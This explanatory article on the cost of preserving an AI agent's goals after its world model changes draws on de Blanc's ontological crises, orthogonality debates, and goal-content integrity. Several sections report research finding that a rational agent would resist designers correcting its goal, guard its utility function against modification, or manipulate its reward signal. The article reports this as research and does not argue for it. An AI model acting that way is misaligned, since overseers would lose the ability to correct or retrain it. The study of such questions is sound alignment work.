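# The computational cost of preserving old goals as an agent's world model improves

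## Goals, world models and the kinds of cost

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. As an agent learns, it may come to represent the world in different terms from those its designers first used to state the goal. It must then either translate the goal into the new terms or lose it. Translating the goal can require memory, processing time or extra training, or it can reduce performance elsewhere.

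Researchers disagree about how large these costs are and what effects they have. Some think a highly intelligent agent can keep almost any goal at almost no extra cost. Others expect agents to drop goals whose upkeep costs more than it returns. Still others think that old goals stop making sense after a large enough change in the agent's world model, and that agents repair these goals by simplifying them. The disagreement matters for AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what people intend, because designers can only write a goal using the concepts they have at the time.

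An agent's world model is the part that represents its surroundings and predicts what its actions will do. The term is used loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together among the things called world models. A state is one way the surroundings might be at a given moment, and a policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it has observed. An ontology is the set of things and states that a world model represents. A utility function assigns each state a score for how much the agent wants it, so if the set of states changes, the agent can be left with scores for states that no longer exist and none for the states that replaced them.

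Performing better gives an agent a reason to keep improving its world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whether or not its designers built one in. The model's guaranteed accuracy rises with the agent's ability. Suppose an action leads from one state to another with probability P, and the agent can complete n subgoals in sequence with a failure rate of δ relative to the best possible agent. An observer who can query the agent's policy can then estimate P with an error of at most √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))). If P is 0.5 and δ is 0, the maximum error is 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to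 agents that see only part of the state.

However, the theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes a fixed set of states. It explains why a capable agent sharpens its predictions, but it doesn't show whether the agent will also replace its concepts, which is the change that causes trouble for a goal.

### When the terms of a goal disappear

The standard example comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An agent trained in classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature, and its designers have defined that goal in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics. Atoms are not fundamental in the new ontology and may not appear in it at all, so the utility function has nothing to evaluate. When an agent's goal is not well defined in its new ontology, the agent faces what de Blanc calls an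 ontological crisis, and it cannot plan toward the goal until it resolves the crisis. Such a goal is a legacy goal, meaning one stated in concepts that the agent's current model has replaced or revised.

One way to preserve a goal with little computation is to define it over the agent's inputs, because the set of possible input sequences stays the same however much the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, the signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may find it easier to manipulate the signal than to change the world.

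Keeping the old goal word for word does not work either. *Ontology identification*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, describes an agent whose task is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the agent can only consider hypotheses in which atoms are basic. Once it has seen the evidence for quantum physics, its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer built of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent now cares about diamond in the universe outside that computer. Its goal has not changed, but we can't predict what it would do in our universe. According to the same entry, this kind of problem is likely to arise well before the agent discovers any new physics, because it may find a more efficient way to represent what it already knows.

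The prospects for preserving the temperature goal are probably better than they look. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives two conditions under which a hidden variable in one model must be recoverable from the hidden variables of another model that makes the same predictions: the parts of the system must be independent of one another given the variable, and each part alone must be enough to determine it. Temperature in a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because every sizeable chunk has the same temperature and, given that temperature, the detailed state of one chunk carries no information about the detailed state of another. So if the quantum model predicts the same behaviour for the chunks, and its own variables fully account for the dependence between them, temperature is a function of those variables. The proof guarantees that this function exists, but does not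 establish how much computation is needed to find it. It also does not cover a gas far from equilibrium, where the chunks differ in temperature.

Similarly, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that people's values survive major changes in physical theory because those values concern things like tables and friends. In a footnote, they leave open what happens to values when high-level concepts like these change.

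### The corridor

De Blanc also worked out a case small enough to compute. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor reports whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

Each model has one table per action, giving the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a further table giving the probability of each sensor reading in each state. De Blanc looks for a function φ that translates states of the new model into states of the old one. Because φ may split one new state across several old ones, with a probability for each, the agent scores a new state by averaging the scores of the corresponding old states, weighted by those probabilities.

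De Blanc finds the map by requiring each model to simulate the other. One can translate a cell of the five-cell model into the four-cell model, make the move there, and translate the result back with a second map, φ⁻¹. The answer should match what the five-cell model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the maps should pair states that give similar sensor readings.

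De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra surprise of an observer who expects outcomes according to one distribution when a different one is true. If an outcome is certain and the observer gave it a probability of one half, the divergence is one bit; if the observer gave it a quarter, two bits. It is zero only when the distributions agree exactly. De Blanc adds up the divergences for every cell, both actions and the sensor readings, in both directions, and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total. He used hill-climbing, a search that starts from random values and makes small changes that improve the total until none is left to make. It got stuck in several different places. The best map from ten runs was this one, where each column shows how a new cell divides among the old ones:

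| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave a score of 1 to old cell 4 and 0 to everything else. Its translation is therefore the bottom row, which gives 1 to the new right end and 0 to the other four cells. The translation fully preserves the goal, and the agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor.

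This goal translates well in the example because the right end has its own sensor reading in both models, so the search can hardly map it anywhere else. The middle of the corridor translates less well. Suppose the agent is in new cell 3 and moves right. The five-cell model predicts cell 4 with certainty. If the prediction goes through the old model instead, the agent starts half in old cell 2 and half in old cell 3, moves to old cells 3 and 4, and is translated back. The result gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50, an error of about one and a half bits. De Blanc's observation that a round trip through both maps nearly recovers the starting point holds for the two ends. The middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, because the old model's four states cannot keep all five new cells distinct.

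### A goal that splits

Now suppose the designers had told the agent to stand in the third cell. In the third row of the same map, new cell 3 scores 0.496, new cell 4 scores 1, and the rest score 0, so the agent goes to new cell 4.

Whether that is the same goal depends on what the designers meant. "Third from the left" and "next to the right end" describe the same cell in a corridor of four cells, but different cells in a corridor of five. The old utility function doesn't record which description mattered, and the map depends on how well the structures of the two models match, not on what the designers wanted. This is less of a problem for goals that give the cells graded values. If the agent had valued each cell by its number, the new scores would be 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4, and it would still prefer each cell to the one on its left.

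The diamond-making agent faces the same difficulty when it learns about neutrons and has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but weighs more, counts as carbon. *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of someone who values warmth and learns that the heat of a fireplace and the heat of a chili pepper are different. The entry suggests that, by default, whatever a valued thing turns out to consist of should inherit its value, but that when a concept splits, it may not be obvious which parts should inherit it. This kind of ambiguity would remain however much computation the agent used.

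### Five kinds of cost

The corridor map has 4 × 5 = 20 entries, and the search also uses a return map with 20 more. For two models with a million states each, a single map has 10¹² entries, or four terabytes at four bytes per entry. De Blanc acknowledges that his method is not computationally tractable for large ontologies.

The figure of a trillion entries combines costs that arise at different times and can be reduced in different ways. The preservation cost of a legacy goal is the storage, computation, training effort or lost performance that keeping it requires. It should be compared with the cost of a goal written from scratch in the agent's current terms, since that goal would also use memory and computing time.

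Storage is the memory needed for the goal and for whatever the agent uses to interpret it. The trillion figure overstates the memory needed when most of the map's entries are zero. Only six of the twenty entries in the corridor map are above zero, and a million-state map that splits each new state across at most two old ones would have no more than two million non-zero entries. Once the agent has worked out the new scores, it can discard the map and keep five numbers, the same number it would store for a goal designed for the five-cell corridor. It needs to keep the old model only if it may want to redo the translation later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generally expects agents to protect their goals, but makes an exception for goals that take too many resources to store.

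Computation per decision is the computation an agent does each time it consults the goal. An agent that has stored its translated scores can look them up. But a model of any realistic size has too many states to list, so its agent would have to run the translation on every outcome it considers. With a full table and a million old states, each outcome takes up to a million multiplications, and the agent repeats this many times for each plan.

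The corridor agent needs no extra training to preserve its goal, because its scores are stored in a table that learning does not change. A neural network, by contrast, stores old and new knowledge in the same adjustable numbers, so training on new material can overwrite old knowledge. Developers may therefore have to use part of each training round to preserve it.

Preserving an old goal can also make an agent perform worse on new material. In the extreme case, the agent keeps planning with the old model that defines the goal. In the corridor example, that model mispredicts a step to the right from the middle cell most of the time. Planning with a close approximation loses less performance, though small errors add up over long plans. In *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, Even-Dar and Mansour studied models made up of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.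 They proved that if a smaller model matches a larger one to within ε at each step, the best plan in the smaller model falls short in the larger one by at most 2εV/(1−γ), where V is the largest total reward available and γ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. With an ε of 0.001 and a γ of 0.99, the shortfall could reach a fifth of V. This is a worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller.

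De Blanc's method breaks down at the remaining step, the search for a translation. To test one candidate pair of maps on two million-state models, the agent must multiply million-by-million matrices. Each product takes around 10¹⁸ multiplications by the schoolbook method, and hill-climbing repeats the test at every step. Better algorithms would help, up to a point. Even-Dar and Mansour showed that an agent can check whether two models are exactly equivalent in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of states. But finding the smallest model that is approximately equivalent to a given one is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in the class NP, and no such method is known. For a million states, Even-Dar and Mansour's own fast method may return a model 2,000 times larger than necessary, or one with 1,000 times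 the permitted error.

The hardness result is about shrinking one model, while de Blanc's problem is to match two, so the result does not transfer directly. It also describes the worst case, and an agent that revises its own model seldom starts from random values. Physicists who took up general relativity knew how it reduces to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit, because that reduction was part of the case for the theory. Engineers can also train a translation between two neural networks from examples, without searching over tables. The search happens once per revision, but the agent uses storage and computation for as long as it keeps the goal.

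### Four things that can happen to a legacy goal

Some time after learning that there are five cells, the agent that wanted the third of four may have re-expressed its goal faithfully, using the scores from de Blanc's map or others that its designers would accept as the same goal. It may instead have forgotten the goal, so that every cell scores the same and it has no reason to move. The goal may have drifted, with the scores shifting a little in each round of learning until the agent prefers the second cell, even though that preference was never chosen. Or the agent may have simplified the goal to "stay away from the ends". It can check this shorter rule with a single sensor reading, but it would then stay in the second cell, whereas the original goal would have sent it to the right.

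Value simplification means that an agent's new values are fewer or briefer and also lead to different choices in some situations. An agent that replaces a long account of atomic motion with the word "temperature" and keeps making the same choices has faithfully re-expressed its goal, not simplified it. Simplification is also easy to confuse with forgetting. An agent that loses one of its ten goals at random ends up with a shorter list too, so a shorter list is evidence of pressure toward simple values only if complicated goals tend to be lost first.

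Logical consistency does not favour any of these outcomes. Arbital compares an agent that has erased all concern for warmth with one that now values the motion of particles instead. Neither has any internal conflict, so a confused agent that wants to be coherent could become either. If agents do tend toward one outcome, the cause must be how they learn or the resources each outcome requires.

This leaves two empirical questions. The first is whether keeping a legacy goal has a measurable cost beyond that of a goal stated in the agent's current terms. The second is whether any such cost pushes agents toward simpler values in particular, or just as readily toward forgetting and drift.

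## The view that keeping an old goal costs almost nothing extra

Some researchers expect that keeping a legacy goal would take a capable agent almost no more computation than having any other goal. They start from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the thesis, an agent could in principle have almost any final goal (one it pursues for its own sake), however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The thesis is about which agents are possible and doesn't address how much computation they would need. As Jessica Taylor points out in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, an agent may exist mathematically and still be much less natural or likely than others.

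### Strong orthogonality

In the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, described in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, building an intelligent agent that pursues a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The entry gives the example of an alien who pays a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a plan would produce, or looking for a plan that produces many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same two problems, so it should do at least as well as an equally intelligent agent working for the money. Some goals are hopeless, such as making a cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero, but they would be just as hopeless for an agent paid to pursue them.

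Yudkowsky counts only the search for actions in the outside world toward a goal's own difficulty. If an agent had special trouble working out how to keep pursuing its goal, or how to build a successor that would pursue it, that would be evidence against strong orthogonality.

The comparison with a hired agent leaves out the computation needed to translate the goal, however. An agent paid per paperclip through centuries of scientific progress would also have to work out what counts as a paperclip in each new theory to collect its fee. Anyone who pursues that goal has to translate it, so strong orthogonality could be true even if translation took a lot of computation. That computation would still be part of preserving the old goal, because an agent whose goal used current concepts wouldn't need it. *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* (Geraschenko, 2016) makes the related objection that the ease of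 searching for plans is evidence of how hard different goals are to accomplish, not how hard they are to hold.

In the discussion under the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky suggested that orthogonality would be true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. A sceptical commenter had assumed a stricter standard, in which the maximiser's relative efficiency approaches 100% as agents become more sophisticated, but thought a 5% gap would be far from catastrophic. If two projects are racing and each one's productivity varies randomly by a factor of about two, the project with a 5% handicap is still the more productive one 48% of the time. The handicap matters more in a long contest because the random variation averages out.

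The same commenter doubted that all goals would require the same resources. If an agent uses only a tiny fraction of its storage and internal communication for its goal, the goal can guide its behaviour only at a coarse scale, so an agent with a complicated goal may have to do slightly more work. The agent could save space by wanting whatever is written in a particular envelope, but even that instruction may be longer than the simplest goals.

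The most concrete support for orthogonality comes from mathematical designs for agents with vast computing power, which work with any utility function. According to Arbital, as of early 2017 the latest designs for agents that could reason about their own modifications needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. If that means 2^(2^n) steps for a proposition of size n, a proposition of size 10 takes more than 10³⁰⁸ steps. Arbital argues that anyone who expects all AIs to end up valuing sapient life must believe that engineers could make such designs efficient for that goal and no other. This is a fair reply to the view that every AI will become benevolent, but designs so far from practical use can't show whether one goal requires 5% more computation than another.

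### Why an agent would pay to keep its goal

Even if keeping a goal takes a lot of computation, an agent may have good reason to do it. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity.

The argument starts from the premise that an agent chooses between options by scoring their expected results with its current utility function. Those results depend partly on what its future self does, and its future self will pursue whatever goal it has then. If the agent lost its present goal, its future self would stop working toward it, and the agent would get less of what it now wants. It therefore has reason to spend resources on keeping that goal. Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, since an agent will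 routinely revise its subgoals as it learns.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes a chess robot that would resist an attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. If the robot expects to win 1,000 games with its goal intact and 600 after the change, it would be willing to give up almost 400 wins to prevent the change. Omohundro expects such systems to store their data redundantly, check it for errors and spread it across different places.

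This argument shows how much computation an agent would be willing to use to keep its goal, not how much the task requires. An agent with a lot at stake would keep its goal even if doing so took a great deal of computation. The argument also works only if the agent can still apply its goal to the futures it is comparing. An agent in an ontological crisis can't, so it can't score a future in which it keeps its goal any higher than one in which it loses it.

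There are exceptions even when the goal is well defined. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI might change its utility function to become better at cooperating and bargaining. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. Here the agent changes its goal because of what others will do in return, not because maintaining the goal takes too many resources. The storage a goal requires is another exception, though Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), thought it was unlikely to matter.

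### A formal version

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when goal-content integrity holds. In one of their models, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of its utility function for the next step. It can choose any function, including its current one. A utility function gives each history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects, multiplying each by a factor γ for every step of delay.

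Suppose a chess-playing agent expects an average score of 0.6 per step, and γ is 0.99. Its expected total is 0.6/(1 − 0.99) = 60. It then finds a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. After the replacement it would have no reason to play well, and its average score by the original function would fall to 0.1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future:

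| Type of agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Current or future (the result is the same) | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current one | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | Its current one | The one it will have then | 60 | About 10 |

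The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that the change would affect how it plays, so it is indifferent and may ruin its goal by accident. The realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions according to its original utility function. To protect its goal, an agent must therefore foresee how a modification would change its behaviour and judge future outcomes by its current utility function.

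A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for example to compute faster, as long as its choices remain optimal. The guarantee covers only situations its choices can lead to, so the agent could lose parts of its goal that apply only in other situations.

In the model, keeping the current utility function takes no computation and the agent can always find the best policy, so we can't use the model to estimate how much computation a legacy goal requires. The agent also can't have an ontological crisis, because its utility function applies to actions and observations rather than states of the world. De Blanc considered a goal of this kind and found it unsatisfactory.

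Everitt and colleagues also point out that a realistic agent will resist if its designers try to correct a badly chosen goal. If the designers intended the utility function to change as the agent learned, the agent would want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. This could be a problem for a goal that has to adapt to new concepts, since the agent would judge each new interpretation by the old one.

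### Writing a goal and paying to keep it

Someone can believe that keeping a goal takes little extra computation and still think the goal is hard to write. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the diamond maximizer, a diamond-making agent, to show how hard it is to write a goal that survives a change in the agent's model of physics, even with unlimited computing power. The designers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, since the known particles may be made of undiscovered ones. Even if they do know, they may be unable to find diamond in the agent's world model. AIXI's hypotheses, for example, are arbitrary programs that predict its inputs. A program that predicts a camera feed well may contain a detailed model of every atom in the room, but there is no general rule for calculating the amount of diamond from it.

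The designers could instead fix the format of the model, so that it represents every carbon atom as an object of type 6 followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function can then count the type-6 objects that are bound to four others. This works until the agent needs a model that includes protons. The commonsense fix is to redefine a carbon atom as an atom whose nucleus has six protons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and describes it as an open problem with no candidate formula.

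If designers solved this problem, the upkeep might resemble one of the entry's suggestions. They would write a program that searches the world model for anything with the structure of diamond, such as clusters of smaller parts in the right numbers, each bound to four similar clusters in a tetrahedron. The agent would store this description and run the search again whenever its model changed. That could take little computation, but it depends on the size of the model and on how hard the structure is to recognise, and Arbital's entry includes no estimate of either.

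A commenter on the entry thought the problem was an artifact of the diamond example. If an agent has learned what a programmer is from its observations, it can use the same method to relearn the concept under its new physics. The agent may then already be doing most of the computation needed to keep its goal up to date. It needs a current concept of diamond to trade with jewellers, or to predict what people will do when they talk about diamond, whatever its own goal is. If it maintains the concept anyway, its goal only has to refer to that concept.

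How much this saves depends on which concepts the agent needs for other purposes. Geraschenko asked whether a powerful agent could have the goal of maximising phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning materials released. Modern chemistry has no use for phlogiston, so the agent would have to maintain the concept solely for its goal, and still decide what to count as phlogiston. Goals about people can require difficult decisions too. Once an agent thinks of minds as sets of abilities and brain regions, it has to decide whether a chimpanzee is a person. According to Arbital, such decisions could involve arbitrarily complicated considerations.

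### Storing a goal for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve detailed values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. The paper uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. An institution could store whole minds and ask them about new cases, rather than having to rely on a written document. The minds could be emulations of human brains, or AIs that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant.

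Storing the goal reliably takes little space. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of flipping, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. More efficient codes can make errors arbitrarily rare while multiplying the storage by only a small constant. Errors in computation can accumulate from step to step, but the extra hardware needed to keep the error rate constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from a million operations to a trillion doubles it. Keeping copies in different places protects against local disasters.

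These methods preserve the record of a goal but don't ensure that an agent can still apply it. The goal in de Blanc's four-cell corridor consists of the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 1. An agent could store these numbers perfectly for a billion years and still not know which cell to stand in once its model of the corridor has five cells. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that error correction doesn't prevent an AI's values from changing as it learns, and that it is unclear what happens to a goal when the concepts in it change their meaning.

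One of its remedies is to restart a stored mind in its original state whenever a new kind of question comes up. The institution would teach the mind enough to understand the question, or teach several copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer. This might keep an old goal applicable, but most of the resources would then go to teaching rather than storage. The mind would have to learn more as new concepts moved further from the old ones, and learning is what threatened its values in the first place. If the copies could not agree, a cautious institution might avoid the question altogether. In the extreme case, it would halt philosophy and technological progress, which would be an enormous loss of performance.

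*AGI and Lock-in* also assumes that the institution has no serious rivals, so it can use very inefficient methods to keep its AIs aligned. There is a fairly strong case that such an institution could preserve its goals, but an agent that has to compete may not be able to use the same methods.

### Physics students and believers

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay published on LessWrong in April 2026, accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible but argues that its goal would require extra computation, because the agent would have to keep translating between its latest understanding of physics and a human-scale concept of bent wire.

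An everyday argument for this view is that people keep their goals without apparent effort when their model of the world changes. Physics students don't usually change their taste in art or lose interest in sex after a course on quantum mechanics, even though the theory drastically changes their ontology. For example, it implies that adding another way for an event to happen can make the event less likely. But people who stop believing in God often change their goals.

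The difference may be in which concepts change. The students' goals concern things like paintings, which they still believe in after the course, so they fit Demski and Garrabrant's point about tables and friends. A believer's goal of serving God refers directly to something missing from the new ontology. The students are therefore good evidence that keeping a goal takes little extra computation when its own concepts survive, but much weaker evidence about goals whose concepts the agent has replaced.

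A physics course doesn't make anyone vastly more intelligent, and a much larger gain in intelligence might change people's goals. But if it changed their goals directly, rather than by changing their concepts, that would not show that translating goals takes a lot of computation.

Loss of faith also isn't clear evidence that keeping an old goal takes much computation. Someone who prayed in order to reach heaven, and stops after deciding there is no heaven, has dropped a subgoal, as any agent would. If they served God for God's own sake, they have lost a final goal, but they lost it because their world model no longer contains anything the goal applies to, not because keeping it took too much computation.

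## The view that agents drop goals that cost more than they return

An agent with good reason to protect its goals may still have reason to discard parts of them. Bostrom lists four reasons for an agent to change its final goals deliberately. One of them, which he calls "storage costs", concerns resources alone. If storing or processing part of a utility function takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that this part will ever make a difference, the agent has reason to simplify its goals and may delete the part.

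Omohundro had described a similar exception four years earlier, in a talk in March 2008. It was one of three cases he listed in which an agent would not want to preserve its utility function, all of which arise because the function exists physically inside the agent. In this case, the function takes up a lot of storage and the agent believes it will never use part of the function. Bostrom's version is broader because it covers processing as well as storage and lets the agent delete something it might have used later.

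Bostrom compares a cost with a probability, but an unlikely situation can matter a great deal, so the rule also needs a stake. Let p be the probability that some part of the goal will change what the agent does, s the amount the agent would lose by acting without that part, and c the cost of keeping it. The agent should keep the part if

p × s > c

where the agent's current utility function measures both s and c.

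Suppose a diamond-making agent's goal includes a clause saying that diamond made of carbon-14 doesn't count. Keeping the clause uses memory and computing time that could produce 10 more carats. In a situation where the clause matters, acting without it would waste 50,000 carats' worth of effort. If the chance of such a situation is 1 in 1,000, deleting the clause has an expected loss of 50 carats, so the agent keeps it. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is only 5 carats, so the agent deletes it. The break-even point is 1 in 5,000.

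The agent makes this decision using a goal that still includes the clause, so the rule follows from the same reasoning as goal-content integrity. That also limits the rule, because resources saved by deleting a goal are useful only for the goals that remain. An agent that wants only diamond might use 5% of its resources to keep that goal usable. If it deleted the goal, it would have no use for the freed 5%, and it would stop making diamond with the other 95%. So an agent following the rule can trim rarely used details from any goal, but it will drop a goal entirely only if it has other goals that can use the savings.

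The rule favours shorter goals to some extent, because if two clauses matter equally, the longer one is more likely to need more computation than it is worth. But the agent will still drop a short clause that never matters and keep a long one that it uses every day.

An agent could also apply the rule badly. In another of Omohundro's exceptions, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent comes to value retaliating against anyone who harms it, and lets others see this. If the threat works, the agent never has to retaliate. An agent that estimated p from how often it had used this part of its goal would delete it, and might then be attacked. Bostrom notes a related limit on the principle that information has no value if it never affects your decisions. The principle assumes that other agents can't see what you know.

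### Values that never win

An agent can sometimes drop a goal without changing its behaviour. Thane Ruthenis suggested an example in a comment on *Value systematization*, a 2023 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. A psychopath loves money and power, and also expects a slight thrill from killing someone in public. Suppose he values the thrill at 2, but the killing would lose him money he values at 5 and power he values at 4. If the losses always outweigh the thrill like this, he can condition himself to stop wanting it. He will make the same choices as before without having to weigh the thrill each time.

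If the thrill were occasionally worth 12, he couldn't delete it without changing some of his choices. Ruthenis suggests replacing it with a value that counts only when it is large enough to change his choice. This would also leave every choice the same and take less computation.

Deleting a value makes sense only if it conflicts with larger values every time, because even a small value can decide between two options that are otherwise equal. The agent also has to be right about which situations it will face. If the psychopath later became a dictator whom nobody could punish, he could kill without losing money or power, and the urge he had removed would have changed what he did. An agent whose world model is still improving will often be wrong about its future situations, so it could delete a value as useless and later learn that it wasn't.

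When the condition holds, deleting a goal doesn't change the agent's choices, so the remaining goals faithfully express the same values. Deletion is therefore weak evidence that agents' values become simpler in any important sense. Ruthenis regards it as a way of tidying up existing moral rules, and doesn't think it explains how someone moves from many separate rules to one general principle.

Training might remove a rarely used goal without the agent deciding to drop it. Ngo imagines an AI that has learned to value acquiring resources and is then trained further in settings where money is the only resource. Wanting money now earns as much reward as wanting resources in general. If the narrower value is simpler to represent, the broader one may disappear. This would be a real change in the AI's values, because it would behave differently when it met other kinds of resources. Ngo adds that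 the same process could remove a hidden dangerous goal if that goal rarely affected what the AI did. He offers this as a possibility and asks readers for relevant evidence.

### How much room a goal takes

How often an agent would delete part of its goal depends on the size of c. For storage, we can estimate c from experiments on how much a neural network can memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random sequences, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The researchers also knew exactly how many bits of information the sequences contained. The models memorised more as the amount of data grew, up to a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the network). Using twice as many digits for each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

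At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 3.6 trillion bits. A goal of a million bits, about as long as 20,000 words of plain text, would take up 0.00003% of that. The largest models in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, so this is an extrapolation, but models of the larger size do exist. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters and put the capacity for facts at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure of about 0.8 bits for models that memorised random labels. The share taken by a million-bit goal depends much more on the size of the model than on which estimate is right:

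| Parameters in the model | At 0.8 bits each | At 2 bits each | At 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Does not fit | 50% | 28% |
| 1 billion | 0.13% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 1 trillion | 0.00013% | 0.00005% | 0.00003% |

The top row fits Bostrom's remark that a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for very complex motivations. In a large model, a goal would take up a tiny share of storage but still displace some facts, since even the largest models run out of room for them. According to Li, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't reliably name both the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Li estimates that an institution's exact founding year takes about 9 bits to store, so a million-bit goal would displace about 110,000 founding years from a model that could hold 400 billion.

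If an agent's performance falls in proportion to the capacity it gives up, storing this goal reduces the total it could achieve by about one part in 3.6 million. Suppose the goal matters only in a rare situation, where acting without it would make the agent lose 1% of that total. The agent should still keep the goal unless the chance of that situation is below about 1 in 36,000.

Better training methods probably won't reduce the storage a goal needs much further. Li found that newer models don't fit more facts into the same number of parameters, although they do fit more reasoning ability. The arbitrary details of a goal are probably like facts in this respect. The goal's share of storage falls because the agent grows while the goal stays the same size.

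That only helps if everything the agent needs to interpret the goal also stays the same size. A translation map between two world models with a million states each might need two million non-zero entries. Storing these would take roughly 100 million bits, or 0.003% of the capacity of a trillion-parameter model. Storing the map as a full table would take a trillion entries and about nine times the model's capacity. If an agent kept all its old world models to interpret its goal, and each model was ten times the size of the one before, the old models would take up about 11% as much space as the current one, however large the agent became.

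### Consulting the goal

An agent could save capacity by keeping its goal in an ordinary file, which would take up almost none of its storage, but it would have to read the file to use it. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a million-bit goal written in plain text would be about 31,000 tokens. If a typical decision took 3,000 tokens of reading and thinking, rereading the whole goal each time would make every decision about eleven times as long, and over 90% of the agent's processing would go to that rereading.

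The agent can avoid most of this by remembering what the goal recommends in common situations. Ngo argues that agents can spread the computation needed to evaluate their values over many actions this way, and that utilitarians already do. They want to maximise total welfare, but they usually follow everyday rules instead of calculating each action's effect on everyone. If our agent reread its goal once every thousand decisions, the average would fall to 31 tokens per decision, adding about 1%. Training the goal into the network could reduce this further. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the goal would occupy about 280,000 parameters, which would account for roughly the same tiny share of the network's processing as of its storage.

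Evaluating a goal can take far more computation than storing it, but how much more depends on how the agent evaluates it. Most of that computation would be needed even if the goal were written in the agent's current concepts. Preserving an old goal adds only the work of translating it into those concepts, which includes recomputing remembered recommendations whenever the concepts behind them change.

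Remembered recommendations can also cause goals to drift. Ruthenis thinks that an ideal agent would never confuse a useful shortcut with the goal behind it, but that humans do. An agent that made this mistake would lose its old goal without judging that the goal took too much computation to preserve.

### Competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that even an agent that would gladly give up resources to keep its goal might lose ground to rivals that don't have to. The paper rejects the expectation that an AI able to reflect on and improve itself will stay bound to a narrow goal it happened to acquire in training. It does accept that a paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it.

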